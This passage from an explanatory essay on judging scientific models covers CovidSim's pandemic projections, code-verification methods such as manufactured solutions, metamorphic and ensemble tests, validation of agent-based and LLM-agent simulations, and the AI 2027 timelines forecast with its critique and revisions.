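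Amplification is, however, a good reason to publish a range of results. In the looser scenario, a single run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other plausible inputs the model reached that number in under 200. A minister who saw only the single run would not have known this. Even the full range of results covers only uncertainty about the chosen parameters, whose own ranges were partly guesses. It does not account for errors in the model's structure.

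### Comparing the model with the real epidemic

Nobody could compare the figure of 510,000 deaths with what happened, because Britain took measures to control the epidemic. The closest thing to a comparison came in June 2020, when the same Imperial team used another model to estimate that lockdown and other measures had prevented 470,000 deaths in the UK by 4 May, according to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020). Adding the deaths that did occur gives about half a million, but this is weak support for Report 9, since nobody observed the epidemic without measures in this case either. Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* reports that researchers there and elsewhere argued in *Nature* that the second model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support its conclusions. Critics also said that Ferguson's model had predicted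 far more deaths in Sweden than occurred under its light restrictions. That would count against the model only if the prediction had assumed the restrictions and changes in behaviour that Sweden actually had.

The scenarios with countermeasures are easier to compare with events because they were closer to what Britain did. In Imperial College London's *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Report 9), the strictest strategy led to at most 48,000 deaths over about two years, even with the highest value of R and the slowest response. Pulse Today reported that the actual toll had passed 40,000 by June 2020. In the 2021 sensitivity analysis, recorded deaths were above the model's range in both scenarios, mainly because the simulated epidemic grew too slowly at the start. The comparison is imperfect because the real lockdown also closed businesses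 and did not follow the model's on-off rule. The team behind the analysis added that Report 9 had never claimed to forecast deaths over the coming months. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once.

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, found a likely reason for the slow start. They ran CovidSim at Edinburgh with the data available in March 2020 and concluded that it would have forecast the first wave well with an R of about 3.5. Report 9 had considered only values from 2.0 to 2.6. Choosing R afterwards is a form of tuning, so the good fit is only modest evidence for the rest of the model. But it suggests that the largest error was in an input, so no review of the code would have found it. This error hardly affects the headline death estimate. In the textbook formula, raising R from 2.4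 to 3.5 increases deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic by only about 10%, because most people catch the disease either way.

Rice and colleagues also used the model to look further ahead. They projected that closing schools could increase total deaths by postponing infections to later waves, and that without a vaccine, no strategy for slowing the epidemic would keep UK deaths below 200,000. In *The study conclusions may be misleading*, a letter to the journal, a retired doctor objected that these results assumed the government would lift its measures after three or four months and never bring them back. The government did reintroduce measures, and vaccination began that December, so these projections can't be tested against the actual death toll either.

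## How can a program be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Testers can still check a program when nobody knows the right answer to the problem it was built for. They can invent a problem whose answer they already know, or work out how the outputs of two runs must be related even if they don't know what either output should be. For example, nobody knew how many deaths CovidSim should have predicted, but anyone could have known that saving its simulated population to a file and loading it again should not change the number.

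### Inventing a problem with a known answer

Many scientific programs solve differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes over space and time. Exact solutions exist mostly for easy cases, which can leave much of the program untested. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, complains that early claims about commercial fluid-flow software were based on very simple flows. In those flows, the part of the equation that describes how moving fluid carries its own momentum has no effect, so the comparison could not reveal a mistake in that part.

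The method of manufactured solutions avoids this problem by working backwards from an answer. Suppose a program calculates the temperature T along a metal rod from the heat equation,

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²,

where t is time, x is the position along the rod, and α is how quickly heat spreads through the metal. The tester then takes these steps:

1. Choose a solution, say T = eˣ sin t.
2. Put it into the equation. The left side comes to eˣ cos t and the right side to α eˣ sin t. These are not equal, so T doesn't solve the heat equation.
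3. Add the difference to the right side as a source term, Q = eˣ cos t − α eˣ sin t. T is now an exact solution of the new equation, as though somebody were heating and cooling every point of the rod by just the right amount.
4. Give the program Q, together with the starting temperatures and the temperatures at the two ends that T implies. Run it and compare the output with T.

No real rod behaves like this, but the test only checks whether the program solves the equation correctly. Roache points out that a realistic solution can be a worse choice, because it often makes some terms in the equation so small that mistakes in them would hardly show. The tester has to choose a solution that exercises every term. With T = x + t, for example, the second derivative is zero everywhere, so a program with the wrong α, or with no heat conduction at all, would still pass.

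### Halving the grid spacing

Even a correct program won't match T exactly, because it divides the rod and the time into small steps, so the tolerance problem comes up again. A convergence test largely avoids it by measuring how fast the error shrinks as the steps get smaller. If the spacing between grid points is h, the error of a method of order p is roughly

E ≈ C hᵖ

when h is small, where C is a constant. Halving h divides the error by 2ᵖ, so the tester can estimate p as log₂(E(h)/E(h/2)) and compare it with the order that mathematicians have worked out for the method.

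Suppose a program uses a second-order method and its error is 0.0400. If halving the grid spacing cuts the error to 0.0101, the ratio is 3.96 and the observed order is about 2, as it should be. If the error falls only to 0.0198, the ratio is 2.02 and the order is about 1, so the program almost certainly has a bug. If the error falls to 0.0390 and then hardly changes on finer grids, the order is close to zero and the program is converging on a wrong answer.

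All three programs had the same error on the coarse grid, so a tester who ran only that grid could not have told them apart at any tolerance. In the earlier buckling example, a 2% bug went undetected because the test allowed 5% for acknowledged error. Here, refining the grid shrinks the acknowledged error at a known rate, while the error from most mistakes does not shrink at that rate.

The test can be extremely sensitive. Roache says that using a cruder formula at a single point on the boundary may barely change the size of the error but still reduce the order of the whole solution to one. *How to train your solver* (2021) describes a fluid-flow program whose observed order dropped to zero when the researchers deliberately added two velocities that they should have subtracted. In *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020),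 one of four planted mistakes still let the program converge on the right answer. The researchers detected that mistake only because the error shrank more slowly than expected.

An unexpected order of convergence can also mean that the expectation was wrong. Roache gives the example of a radiation program that Pautz tested with manufactured solutions. An earlier analysis in one dimension had suggested third-order convergence for every quantity, but some quantities converged at second order in three dimensions. Pautz also found coding mistakes, including some in the routines that read the input.

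### Salari and Knupp's planted mistakes

Salari and Knupp tested the method itself in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000). Salari had written a program for fluid flow and verified it. Knupp then planted mistakes in it without telling him what they were, and Salari looked for them with manufactured solutions. There were 21 cases, including one in which Knupp had changed nothing. According to Roache, Salari caught all ten mistakes that would have affected the solution's accuracy, as well as several less serious ones. He missed several that did not affect the order of convergence, as both had reason to expect.

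Catching all ten mistakes is impressive, but ten is a small sample. A method that catches only 74% of such mistakes would still catch ten in a row about one time in twenty. One of the method's advocates chose the mistakes, and he may not have thought of the kinds that programmers make by accident.

The method can't detect some mistakes, such as a fault that makes the program take longer to reach the same answer. It also can't detect a bad decision about where the simulated region ends, such as a boundary too close to an aircraft wing, because that error doesn't shrink as the grid gets finer. The tester may not try every option, since a program may have a hundred combinations of them. The test can contain mistakes too. In one case Roache describes, the software that generated the source terms wrote its constants with too few digits, which spoiled the first results.

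Most importantly, the tester derives Q from the same equation the programmer used. If that equation is wrong, the program will still converge, but to the solution of the wrong equation.

Some projects, such as PyLith, which simulates movements of the Earth's crust, routinely run these *Method of Manufactured Solutions* tests. Roache nonetheless advises users not to assume that anybody has verified a commercial, open-source or government program. Rider, another specialist he cites, says the method puts a large burden on developers and the source terms are prone to error. The method also works only for programs that solve differential equations. CovidSim simulates individual people, so there is no source term to add and no expected order of convergence.

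### Comparing runs with one another

Metamorphic testing works for a much wider range of programs. It checks a metamorphic relation, which is a known relation between the outputs of two or more runs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right output of any of them. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that calculates sines. Few people know the sine of 10°, but it must equal the sine of 370°. If the program gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

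The tester identifies a relation and runs the program on an ordinary input, then changes the input as the relation prescribes, runs the program again, and compares the two outputs. For a simple epidemic model, in which infected people pass on a disease at random until they recover, a tester might use the following relations.

**A transmission rate of zero must produce no new cases.** The tester repeats any run with the transmission rate set to zero. The total number of people ever infected must equal the number infected at the start. If it is higher, some part of the program is adding infections without using the transmission rate, perhaps a separate routine for schools.

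**In a correct program, renumbering people changes the results only by chance.** Suppose a program works through a list of people once a day, children first, and mistakenly lets newly infected people infect others further down the list on the same day. If the tester puts the adults first instead, the epidemic will spread differently. But renumbering also changes which random numbers each person gets, so the totals will differ a little even in a correct program, and the tester has to compare averages over many runs. With 200 runs of each version and a standard deviation of 40 infections between runs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 4. Averages of 412 and 409 would be no cause for concern, but 412 and 389 would be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference, the tester would need about 1,500 runs of each version.

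**A higher transmission rate does not lower expected infections.** This also has to be a claim about averages, because an epidemic with a high transmission rate can still die out if the first patient recovers before infecting anyone. A violation could reveal a reversed sign or a program that divides by the rate when it should multiply. The relation holds for the simple model but not necessarily for CovidSim, where the simulated government closed schools when intensive care admissions passed a threshold. Faster transmission could trigger the closures sooner and might in some cases reduce total infections. A tester who overlooked this policy could report a bug that didn't exist.

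A program that mistakenly doubled every transmission rate would pass all three tests. Doubling zero still gives zero, renumbering the people still changes nothing, and higher rates still cause more infections. The textbook formula from the previous section could catch this mistake, because it gives a known answer for a special case. If each case infects 2.4 others at the start, about 88% of the population should eventually catch the disease, but the faulty program would give about 99%.

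### How many faults do metamorphic tests find?

Kanewala and Bieman report that metamorphic testing of programs that solve differential equations uncovered faults that testing on special cases with known answers could not. Other researchers in their review used a statistical version, like the comparison of averages above, on health care simulations. But Kanewala and Bieman, whose search ended in January 2013, found no evidence that scientists were using the technique outside research studies.

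Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models*, knew of no earlier work that applied metamorphic testing to ocean models. They tried it on a small program that calculates surface currents from a map of sea level and averages their kinetic energy. The map's right edge joins its left, but one of their two versions of the program wrongly treated these as real edges. That version passed when they reversed the map, swapped its axes, or rescaled the inputs in ways that should cancel out. It failed when they shifted the whole map sideways and moved the columns that fell off one edge to the other. The average energy should have stayed the same, but it changed because different parts of the ocean were now at the edge.

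The choice of relations therefore matters. A tester who stopped after the reversals would have missed the fault. Hiremath and colleagues also note that a failed relation reveals a fault but not its location.

Two recent papers propose more systematic ways to choose tests. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, observe that most earlier studies used arbitrary relations and inputs, with no measure of how thorough the testing was. They propose that the inputs should exercise as much of the program as possible and that the tester should check each one against at least k different relations. In experiments on seven programs, sets of tests that scored higher on their measure usually found more faults. Zhou and colleagues study which inputs to run when there isn't time for many. They divide the possible inputs into groups and take test cases from each in proportion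 to its size. They prove that this is never worse than choosing at random, and it generally beat rival strategies on eight programs with 184 planted faults. Neither result shows how many faults remain, but an evaluator who knows that a model passed "metamorphic tests" can at least ask how many relations the developers used and how different they were.

Hiremath and colleagues proposed an algorithm to find the relations automatically. It searches for changes to the input that leave the output the same, with a penalty for changes too similar to those it has already found. It found several relations, but the researchers suspect that each was a chain of simpler ones, which would make it hard to explain in terms of ocean physics.

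A deeper difficulty is that the algorithm learns the relations by running a program, so it finds relations that this program satisfies. If it ran on the faulty ocean program, it would reject the sideways shift, the one relation that exposes the bug. It might also accept a relation that holds only because of a bug. Somebody still has to check each relation against the physics, or try it on a second program that they have better reason to trust.

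### Conservation and restart checks

Climate centres have long used similar tests, mostly without calling them metamorphic. Easterbrook (2010), in *Verification and Validation of Earth System Models*, describes several that developers can automate. In a restart test, they run the model for, say, ten days, then repeat the run but stop it after five days, save its state and restart from there. The results must be identical. If they aren't, the programmers may have forgotten to save a variable. Developers also run the model on different arrangements of processors, which can reveal mistakes in how the processors exchange data. *Property Testing for Ocean Models. Can We Specify It?* (2025) lists both kinds of test as common practice for ocean models. Neither can detect a mistake that affects both runs in the same way, such as a wrong value for the saltiness of rivers.

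Conservation checks can find errors within a single run. Water evaporates from the ocean, falls on land as rain and returns through rivers, and the total amount must stay the same. The checks usually belong in the part of the program that passes water, salt and carbon between the simulated ocean, atmosphere and land. They would show, for example, if some river water never reached the sea.

Rounding and approximation make a model gain or lose small amounts of water and energy, so modellers have to set a limit. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, requires average rainfall to exceed average evaporation by less than 0.05 mm per day in a run with pre-industrial conditions. A model that created 0.05 mm of water a day would add 1.8 metres across the globe in a century. The limit on the average energy imbalance is 0.5 watts per square metre, about a seventh of the forcing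 from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

A model can conserve water and still put rain in the wrong place. Conservation checks on water and salt would probably have missed the ICON bug that switched off the drag of sea ice on the ocean, since the bug didn't create or destroy water or salt. A metamorphic relation might have caught it. Increasing the friction between ice and water should slow the eddies under the ice, but in the faulty model no friction acted on the water. Proske and colleagues may therefore have been too pessimistic about tests, though somebody would have had to think of this relation beforehand.

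### Bit-for-bit comparison

When programmers reorganise code or add an optional feature, the existing results should stay the same. They can check this by running the old and new versions for a few simulated days and comparing the outputs down to the last binary digit. Easterbrook says this catches most, but not all, of the errors that would affect the simulated climate, and it takes far less computing time than simulating decades with both versions.

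The drawback is that harmless changes can also alter the last digits. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Price-Broncucia (2025) explains in *The ensemble consistency test* that new hardware, a new compiler (the software that translates code into machine instructions) or a mathematically equivalent formula can all break bit-for-bit agreement. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, these tiny differences grow. E3SM is a US climate model. According to the project's *Moving Beyond Bit-for-bit*, its developers had to treat every such change as though it might alter the simulated climate and send it through a slow review that often relied on subjective opinion.

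An ensemble consistency test checks whether a new version of a model gives results statistically consistent with those of a trusted version, instead of requiring identical digits. The developers run the trusted version many times from very slightly different starting temperatures, measure how much the results vary, and check whether the new version's results fall within that range. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015) reports that such a test had already detected errors in both software and hardware. *Nine time steps* describes a version of the test that needs less computing because it runs only nine steps of the simulation.

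*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) used a related test after an AI agent had translated the atmospheric model NICAM from Fortran to C++. The researchers first compared individual routines with recorded outputs from the Fortran version. They then ran both versions for ten simulated days from the same starting states, which differed from one another by at most a ten-billionth of a degree or so. For each quantity they calculated

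z = (x − m)/s,

where x is the result from the new version, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the Fortran runs. For example, if average rainfall in the Fortran runs was 3.00 mm per day with a standard deviation of 0.01, a result of 3.005 gives a z of 0.5 and is unremarkable, but 3.05 gives a z of 5 and probably means that the translation has a mistake. Agreement is evidence only about the quantities that the researchers compared, and only over ten days. A mistake in something that changes slowly, such as deep soil moisture, might take years to show.

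Bit-for-bit and ensemble tests both take the old version as the standard, so they miss any mistakes the new version inherits from it. The model could have passed such comparisons for almost ten years while the sea-ice drag was missing, and the version that corrected the error would have failed. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) notes that many changes, such as adding a new physical process, are supposed to alter the results. Developers can't test these changes by checking for agreement with the old version.

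### Testing the parts

For changes like these, developers can test the new component by itself. Easterbrook summarises a sequence of tests for atmosphere models that Pope and Davies proposed in 2002. Modellers might first reduce the air's motion to two dimensions, where exact solutions are sometimes available. They might then test a cloud scheme in a single column of air, with measured conditions at its sides. Later, they might run the atmosphere model over a planet covered by ocean, which removes the complications of mountains and coasts.

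Small parts of a program are easier to check because fewer approximations accumulate in them. Kanewala and Bieman cite work by Clune and colleagues, who split old code into testable pieces and found two faults that tests of the whole system could not reveal. Clune and colleagues also found that tests of individual pieces were almost non-existent in climate modelling. Easterbrook suggests this is partly because modellers find it hard to say what the correct result for an individual piece of code would be. Metamorphic relations could help, since it is often easier to say that more moisture should not produce less cloud than to say exactly how much cloud there should be.

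Tests of a single column of air cannot show how it will interact with neighbouring columns or with large-scale winds. Two components may also pass all their own tests but fail together because one outputs temperatures in Celsius and the other needs them in kelvin. If modellers have tuned a cloud scheme to compensate for errors elsewhere, as Lenhard described, testing it alone reveals little about whether the complete model will work.

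### Correct code for the wrong formula

Easterbrook mentions climate modellers who discovered that they had used a natural logarithm where they needed a base-10 logarithm, mainly because the published paper was unclear. The natural logarithm of a number is about 2.3 times its base-10 logarithm. A tester who read the paper the same way would have built the same mistake into a manufactured solution, and the code would have passed. It would also have passed a restart test. It would have satisfied a relation requiring the output to rise with the input, because both logarithms do. A comparison with measurements might have revealed the mistake, or a reader who knew what the formula was for might have noticed it.

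These tests are also useful when an output looks strange. Vogel, Druskat and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science*, consider a program that predicts unusual properties for a new material. The scientist may have discovered something interesting, chosen an unsuitable theory or settings, or run into a bug. If the program has passed demanding tests, a bug is less likely, but the other two explanations remain. A materials scientist can sometimes decide between them by making a sample and measuring it, but a climate scientist can't yet measure the climate of 2100.

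## How are models judged that make no detailed predictions?

Modellers don't always want a specific prediction. Schelling wanted to know whether mild preferences could be enough to segregate a city. An energy economist may want to compare ways of meeting a carbon limit by 2055, and a forecaster may want a rough date for a technology that nobody has built. Evaluators can test the code of such models with the methods of the previous section, but they can't compare the main output with an observation, or can't do so for years. They have to rely more on whether the ideas behind a model make sense and whether its conclusions still hold when somebody changes it.

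### Reviewing the idea before the program

*Validation and Verification of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2004) distinguishes the conceptual model, a mathematical, logical or verbal description of a system, from the program that implements it. Reviewers of the conceptual model ask whether its theories and assumptions are correct and whether it represents the system reasonably for the intended purpose.

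Reviewers begin with the assumptions they can test. A model of a hospital might assume that patients arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Reviewers can check this against admission records, using those of other hospitals if the modelled one has not been built. They then check that the modellers used each theory only where its conditions hold, and that each part of the model has the right amount of detail. Hospital experts read the flowchart or equations to judge whether they are reasonable, and follow individual patients through the model's logic step by step. If any of these checks reveals an error, the modellers revise the conceptual model and the review starts again.

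Much of this is expert judgement, and Sargent objects to hiding that behind a numerical score. A model can get a passing score and still have a defect that needs fixing. He prefers a table that lists each check, its result and how confident the evaluators are in it. When nobody can observe the system, he says evaluators can only explore how the model behaves and compare it with other models, and he thinks they usually can't reach high confidence.

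Sargent also prefers independent reviewers to work alongside the developers. He cites Wood, who concluded from evaluating energy models that a complete review of a finished model takes a lot of time and money for what it achieves.

### What Schelling's model can and cannot show

Suppose each individual in Schelling's model wants at least three of their eight neighbours to belong to their own group. If two equal groups start randomly mixed on an almost full board, about 14% of individuals have fewer than three such neighbours and want to move. Another 22% have exactly three, so they may want to move if one of those three leaves. Departures therefore cause more departures, and the board can end up much more segregated than anyone wanted.

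If a mild preference can be enough to segregate a city, segregation alone doesn't prove strong prejudice. But the model doesn't show that preferences segregated any real city, or what a housing policy would achieve there. More generally, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that agent-based models provide sufficient explanations, not necessary ones.

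They also describe a common complaint that Schelling's model made segregation look natural and ignored causes such as structural racism and red-lining (lenders' refusal to give mortgages in certain neighbourhoods). This is a good objection to using the model to explain a particular city. Someone reviewing the conceptual model would reach the same conclusion without testing its output, because real households cannot move to any free home they like. But the objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that mild preferences can produce segregation. Larooij and Törnberg think the model is insightful because it is so simple.

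### Matching several patterns at once

The main objection to judging a model by the pattern it produces is that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, as red-lining could produce a segregated map. Ecologists who build agent-based models respond with pattern-oriented modelling, which requires a model to reproduce several patterns at once. For example, if red-lining were the main cause, segregation should be stronger among home-owners than among renters, and its boundaries should follow the lenders' old maps, whereas Schelling's mechanism gives no reason to expect either pattern.

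Suppose there are 20 wrong mechanisms, and each has a 50% chance of matching any given pattern by luck. About ten will match any one pattern. If the patterns are independent, each mechanism has about a 3% chance of matching five, so on average fewer than one of the 20 will match all five.

The patterns often aren't independent, though. Segregation in 50 cities is closer to one pattern than to 50 if the cities have similar histories. As with hindcasts, patterns count for less if the modeller tuned the model to match them. Modellers can only use the method to choose between mechanisms that somebody has thought of. Several mechanisms may also operate together, as they probably do in real cities.

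### Changing the assumptions and rebuilding the model

Evaluators can also ask whether a conclusion holds when the assumptions change. Suppose a model of a country's electricity supply finds that the cheapest way to meet a carbon limit in 30 years relies mostly on nuclear power. Over that time, solar costs would fall to 40% of today's level if they dropped by 3% a year, and to 8% if they dropped by 8% a year. If the model prefers nuclear power only in the first case, that result mostly reflects the assumption about solar. If delaying investment raises the total cost in both cases, that conclusion deserves more trust. Sensitivity analysis automates this for numerical inputs, but modellers also need to vary the model's structure. For instance, the model may assume that investors know all future prices, and modellers can't find out how much that matters by changing the price of solar panels.

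Another test is for someone else to write the program again from its description. Larooij and Törnberg report that studies found that agent-based models could almost never be replicated, and that some published findings resulted from software bugs. A failed replication may also mean that the description left something out.

Ecologists introduced a standard format called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) in 2006 to make such omissions less likely. Modellers who use it must state the model's purpose, what it contains, the order of events, the design principles, the starting conditions, the input data, and the full rules of every part. Even for Schelling's model, the modeller would have to say whether individuals move one at a time, whether they choose the nearest suitable square or a random one, and what happens at the edge of the board. Any of these choices might affect the result.

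A companion format, TRACE, documents how the modellers evaluated the model. They record where the data came from, how they checked the concepts and the code, which observations they used for tuning, how sensitive the results are, and whether the model matches any data they did not use to build it. Neither format ensures that a model is right. A model with a complete ODD description may still have a central rule with no evidence behind it, but the description makes that rule easy to find.

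### Simulated people that run on language models

Since 2023, some researchers have replaced the simple rules in agent-based models with large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text. The researcher gives each agent a personality and perhaps a memory, and the agents then talk, trade or spread rumours. These agents look far more realistic than Schelling's individuals, so they might seem easier to validate.

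Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 of these studies and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective validation and 22 used it as their only main method. As their main evidence, 14 studies used resemblance to well-known social patterns, 12 used judgements of how believable the agents were, and 12 used comparisons with data from real people (some studies used more than one). The judges were experts (often the researchers themselves), paid online workers, or other language models. No study included an adequate sensitivity analysis, and most relied on a single run.

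Comparing agents with real data doesn't help much if the data don't bear on the question being studied. Researchers often simulate a social media platform to find out how a change to its algorithm would affect users, but check whether the agents' posts read like human posts. Larooij and Törnberg point out that the effect of the algorithm depends more on when and how users react to one another. One study did compare such reactions and found that its agents conformed to one another more than people do.

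Using language models as agents also weakens the argument from patterns. If the agents form echo chambers, this may be because people behave that way, or because the training text contained many descriptions of echo chambers. A simulated war may follow real alliances because the training text included the history. Researchers tested for this in one war simulation by comparing runs that named the countries with runs that kept them anonymous. Few of the other checks in the review could show whether a result came from the training text or from the mechanism being simulated.

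Later work found that the agents are also too alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review by Wu and colleagues in which most studies that measured variation found less of it than in human populations. Too little variation can change the outcome. In an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people will each join a riot once enough others have. One person needs no others, one needs one, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If everyone instead needed the average number, 49.5, nobody would start.

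### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with a forecast of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The forecast came from about 300 lines of code, with separate inputs from the forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic.

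The simpler of its two methods used a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliable success. The best 80% horizon in early 2025 was about 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought it would need one of 10 years.

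If the horizon H starts at H₀ and doubles every T₀ months, then after t months

H = H₀ × 2^(t/T₀).

The forecasters gave this exponential curve a probability of about 40%, with T₀ at 4.5 months. They gave another 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, worked out what this implies. The first n doublings take

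T₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T₀(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months. However large n is, this never exceeds 10T₀, or 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting point.

The threshold matters much less on the superexponential curve, where each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. In working hours, Jurkovic's threshold is about 1,000 times the starting horizon, or ten doublings, which take 45 months on the exponential curve and 29 on the superexponential one. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 on the superexponential one. The 10% was therefore one of the most influential numbers in the model, but the forecasters had treated it as certain and given little reason for it.

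Both curves also included a speedup from AI's help with AI research, so even the "exponential" one grew faster than exponentially. The code made algorithmic research progress at a rate of

V = m₀(m_f/m₀)^(p/p_f),

where m₀ is the rate at the start, m_f the rate once superhuman coders exist, and p/p_f the fraction of the way there. It then averaged V with 1, because growth in computing power got no speedup. The critique ran this equation backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

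The forecasters preferred their second method, which started from scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to these scores to predict when AI would match the best human. But the simulation used only dates the forecasters had entered by hand, not the fitted curve. The fit gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland had entered one from September 2025 to January 2031. A reader of the write-up could easily have thought the data determined this step. Lifland said the fit had informed his estimate. A graph the team had shared publicly also turned out not to come from the model.

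Finally, the critique presented six curves, each of which arguably fits the past data if one accepts a plausible reason to ignore some of the points. They reach the two thresholds at very different times:

| Assumption about the time horizon | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's superexponential curve, with speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
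| The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

### The reply and the revisions

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors. They accepted several of the mistakes, paid titotal a $500 bounty, and dropped an argument for superexponential growth that in fact counted against it. They rejected the objection that the model included effects without data, arguing that leaving out an important effect is also an assumption. They still thought the model was the "least bad" one available.

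When titotal fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores without setting a maximum, it levelled off at about the current score, which implied that AI had almost stopped improving. Lifland reasonably replied that the curve's maximum was about 0.5, while known solutions to the tasks scored 1.0. Someone who knew the tasks could therefore rule out the curve even though it fitted the data well.

Lifland had prepared a new version before the critique appeared. It treated the 10% as uncertain and moved his median dates about two years later, to 2029 and 2030 for the two methods. It still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at 25% to 40%. The group later built a different model, centred on when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date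 for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

### Did the flaws predict the direction of the error?

Most of the flaws in the original model suggested that its dates were too early. With Jurkovic's median inputs, its superexponential curve passed an 80% horizon of 1.5 months, or about 250 working hours, in mid-2026. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the actual figure reached 3 hours in April 2026. The curve was far too fast, as one would have expected from reading the code. (The simulation's full range of dates was much wider than this one curve.)

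But the simplest alternative was too slow. The best 50% horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for a model released in February 2026. That is about 12-fold growth in 11 months. METR's original long-run trend of one doubling every seven months would have produced 3-fold growth. Without the research speedup, the *AI 2027* curves would have produced about 5-fold (exponential) or 6-fold (superexponential) growth. Actual growth was faster than all of these, which suggests that Jurkovic's curve was too fast mainly because of the speedup.

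This comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, and few of them were long enough to challenge the newest model. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this much too conservative. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of analysing METR's data changed the doubling time by less than 10%. It also found that a plausible error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the 12-fold figure were wrong by that much, the true growth could be anywhere from 5-fold to 28-fold, a range that still excludes the long-run trend.

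*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the report added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

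Todd scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The scenario's own authors estimated that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which made it one of the most accurate forecasts. In some respects the scenario was too slow. It had the largest AI company earning 38 billion dollars a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about 65 billion. Somebody who read the critique in June 2025 would have been right to conclude that the scenario was too fast, but would probably have done worse by switching to a typical forecast.

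The revised model then erred in the other direction. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, five months ahead of the original scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had put the probability of such a large speedup by then below 4%, and they could not say with confidence why it had been so low.

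Reading a model can show that one of its steps pushes the answer up or down, but not the combined effect of everything the modellers left out, which may be larger and may go the other way. The critique's more general warning, that the range of uncertainty in *AI 2027* was still much too narrow, has held up better. It gets some support from one surprise, which had a probability of less than 4% under the later model.

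METR's estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. AI also showed signs of being weaker at the less measurable parts of research. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of them useful.

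Lifland and colleagues nevertheless changed their forecasts sharply. They now think an AI company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In one method, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, which gave a median of February 2027. These futures were rare in the original simulation, so the result depends on combinations of inputs that the forecasters had recently thought unlikely. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

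## What do benchmarks and comparisons between models show?

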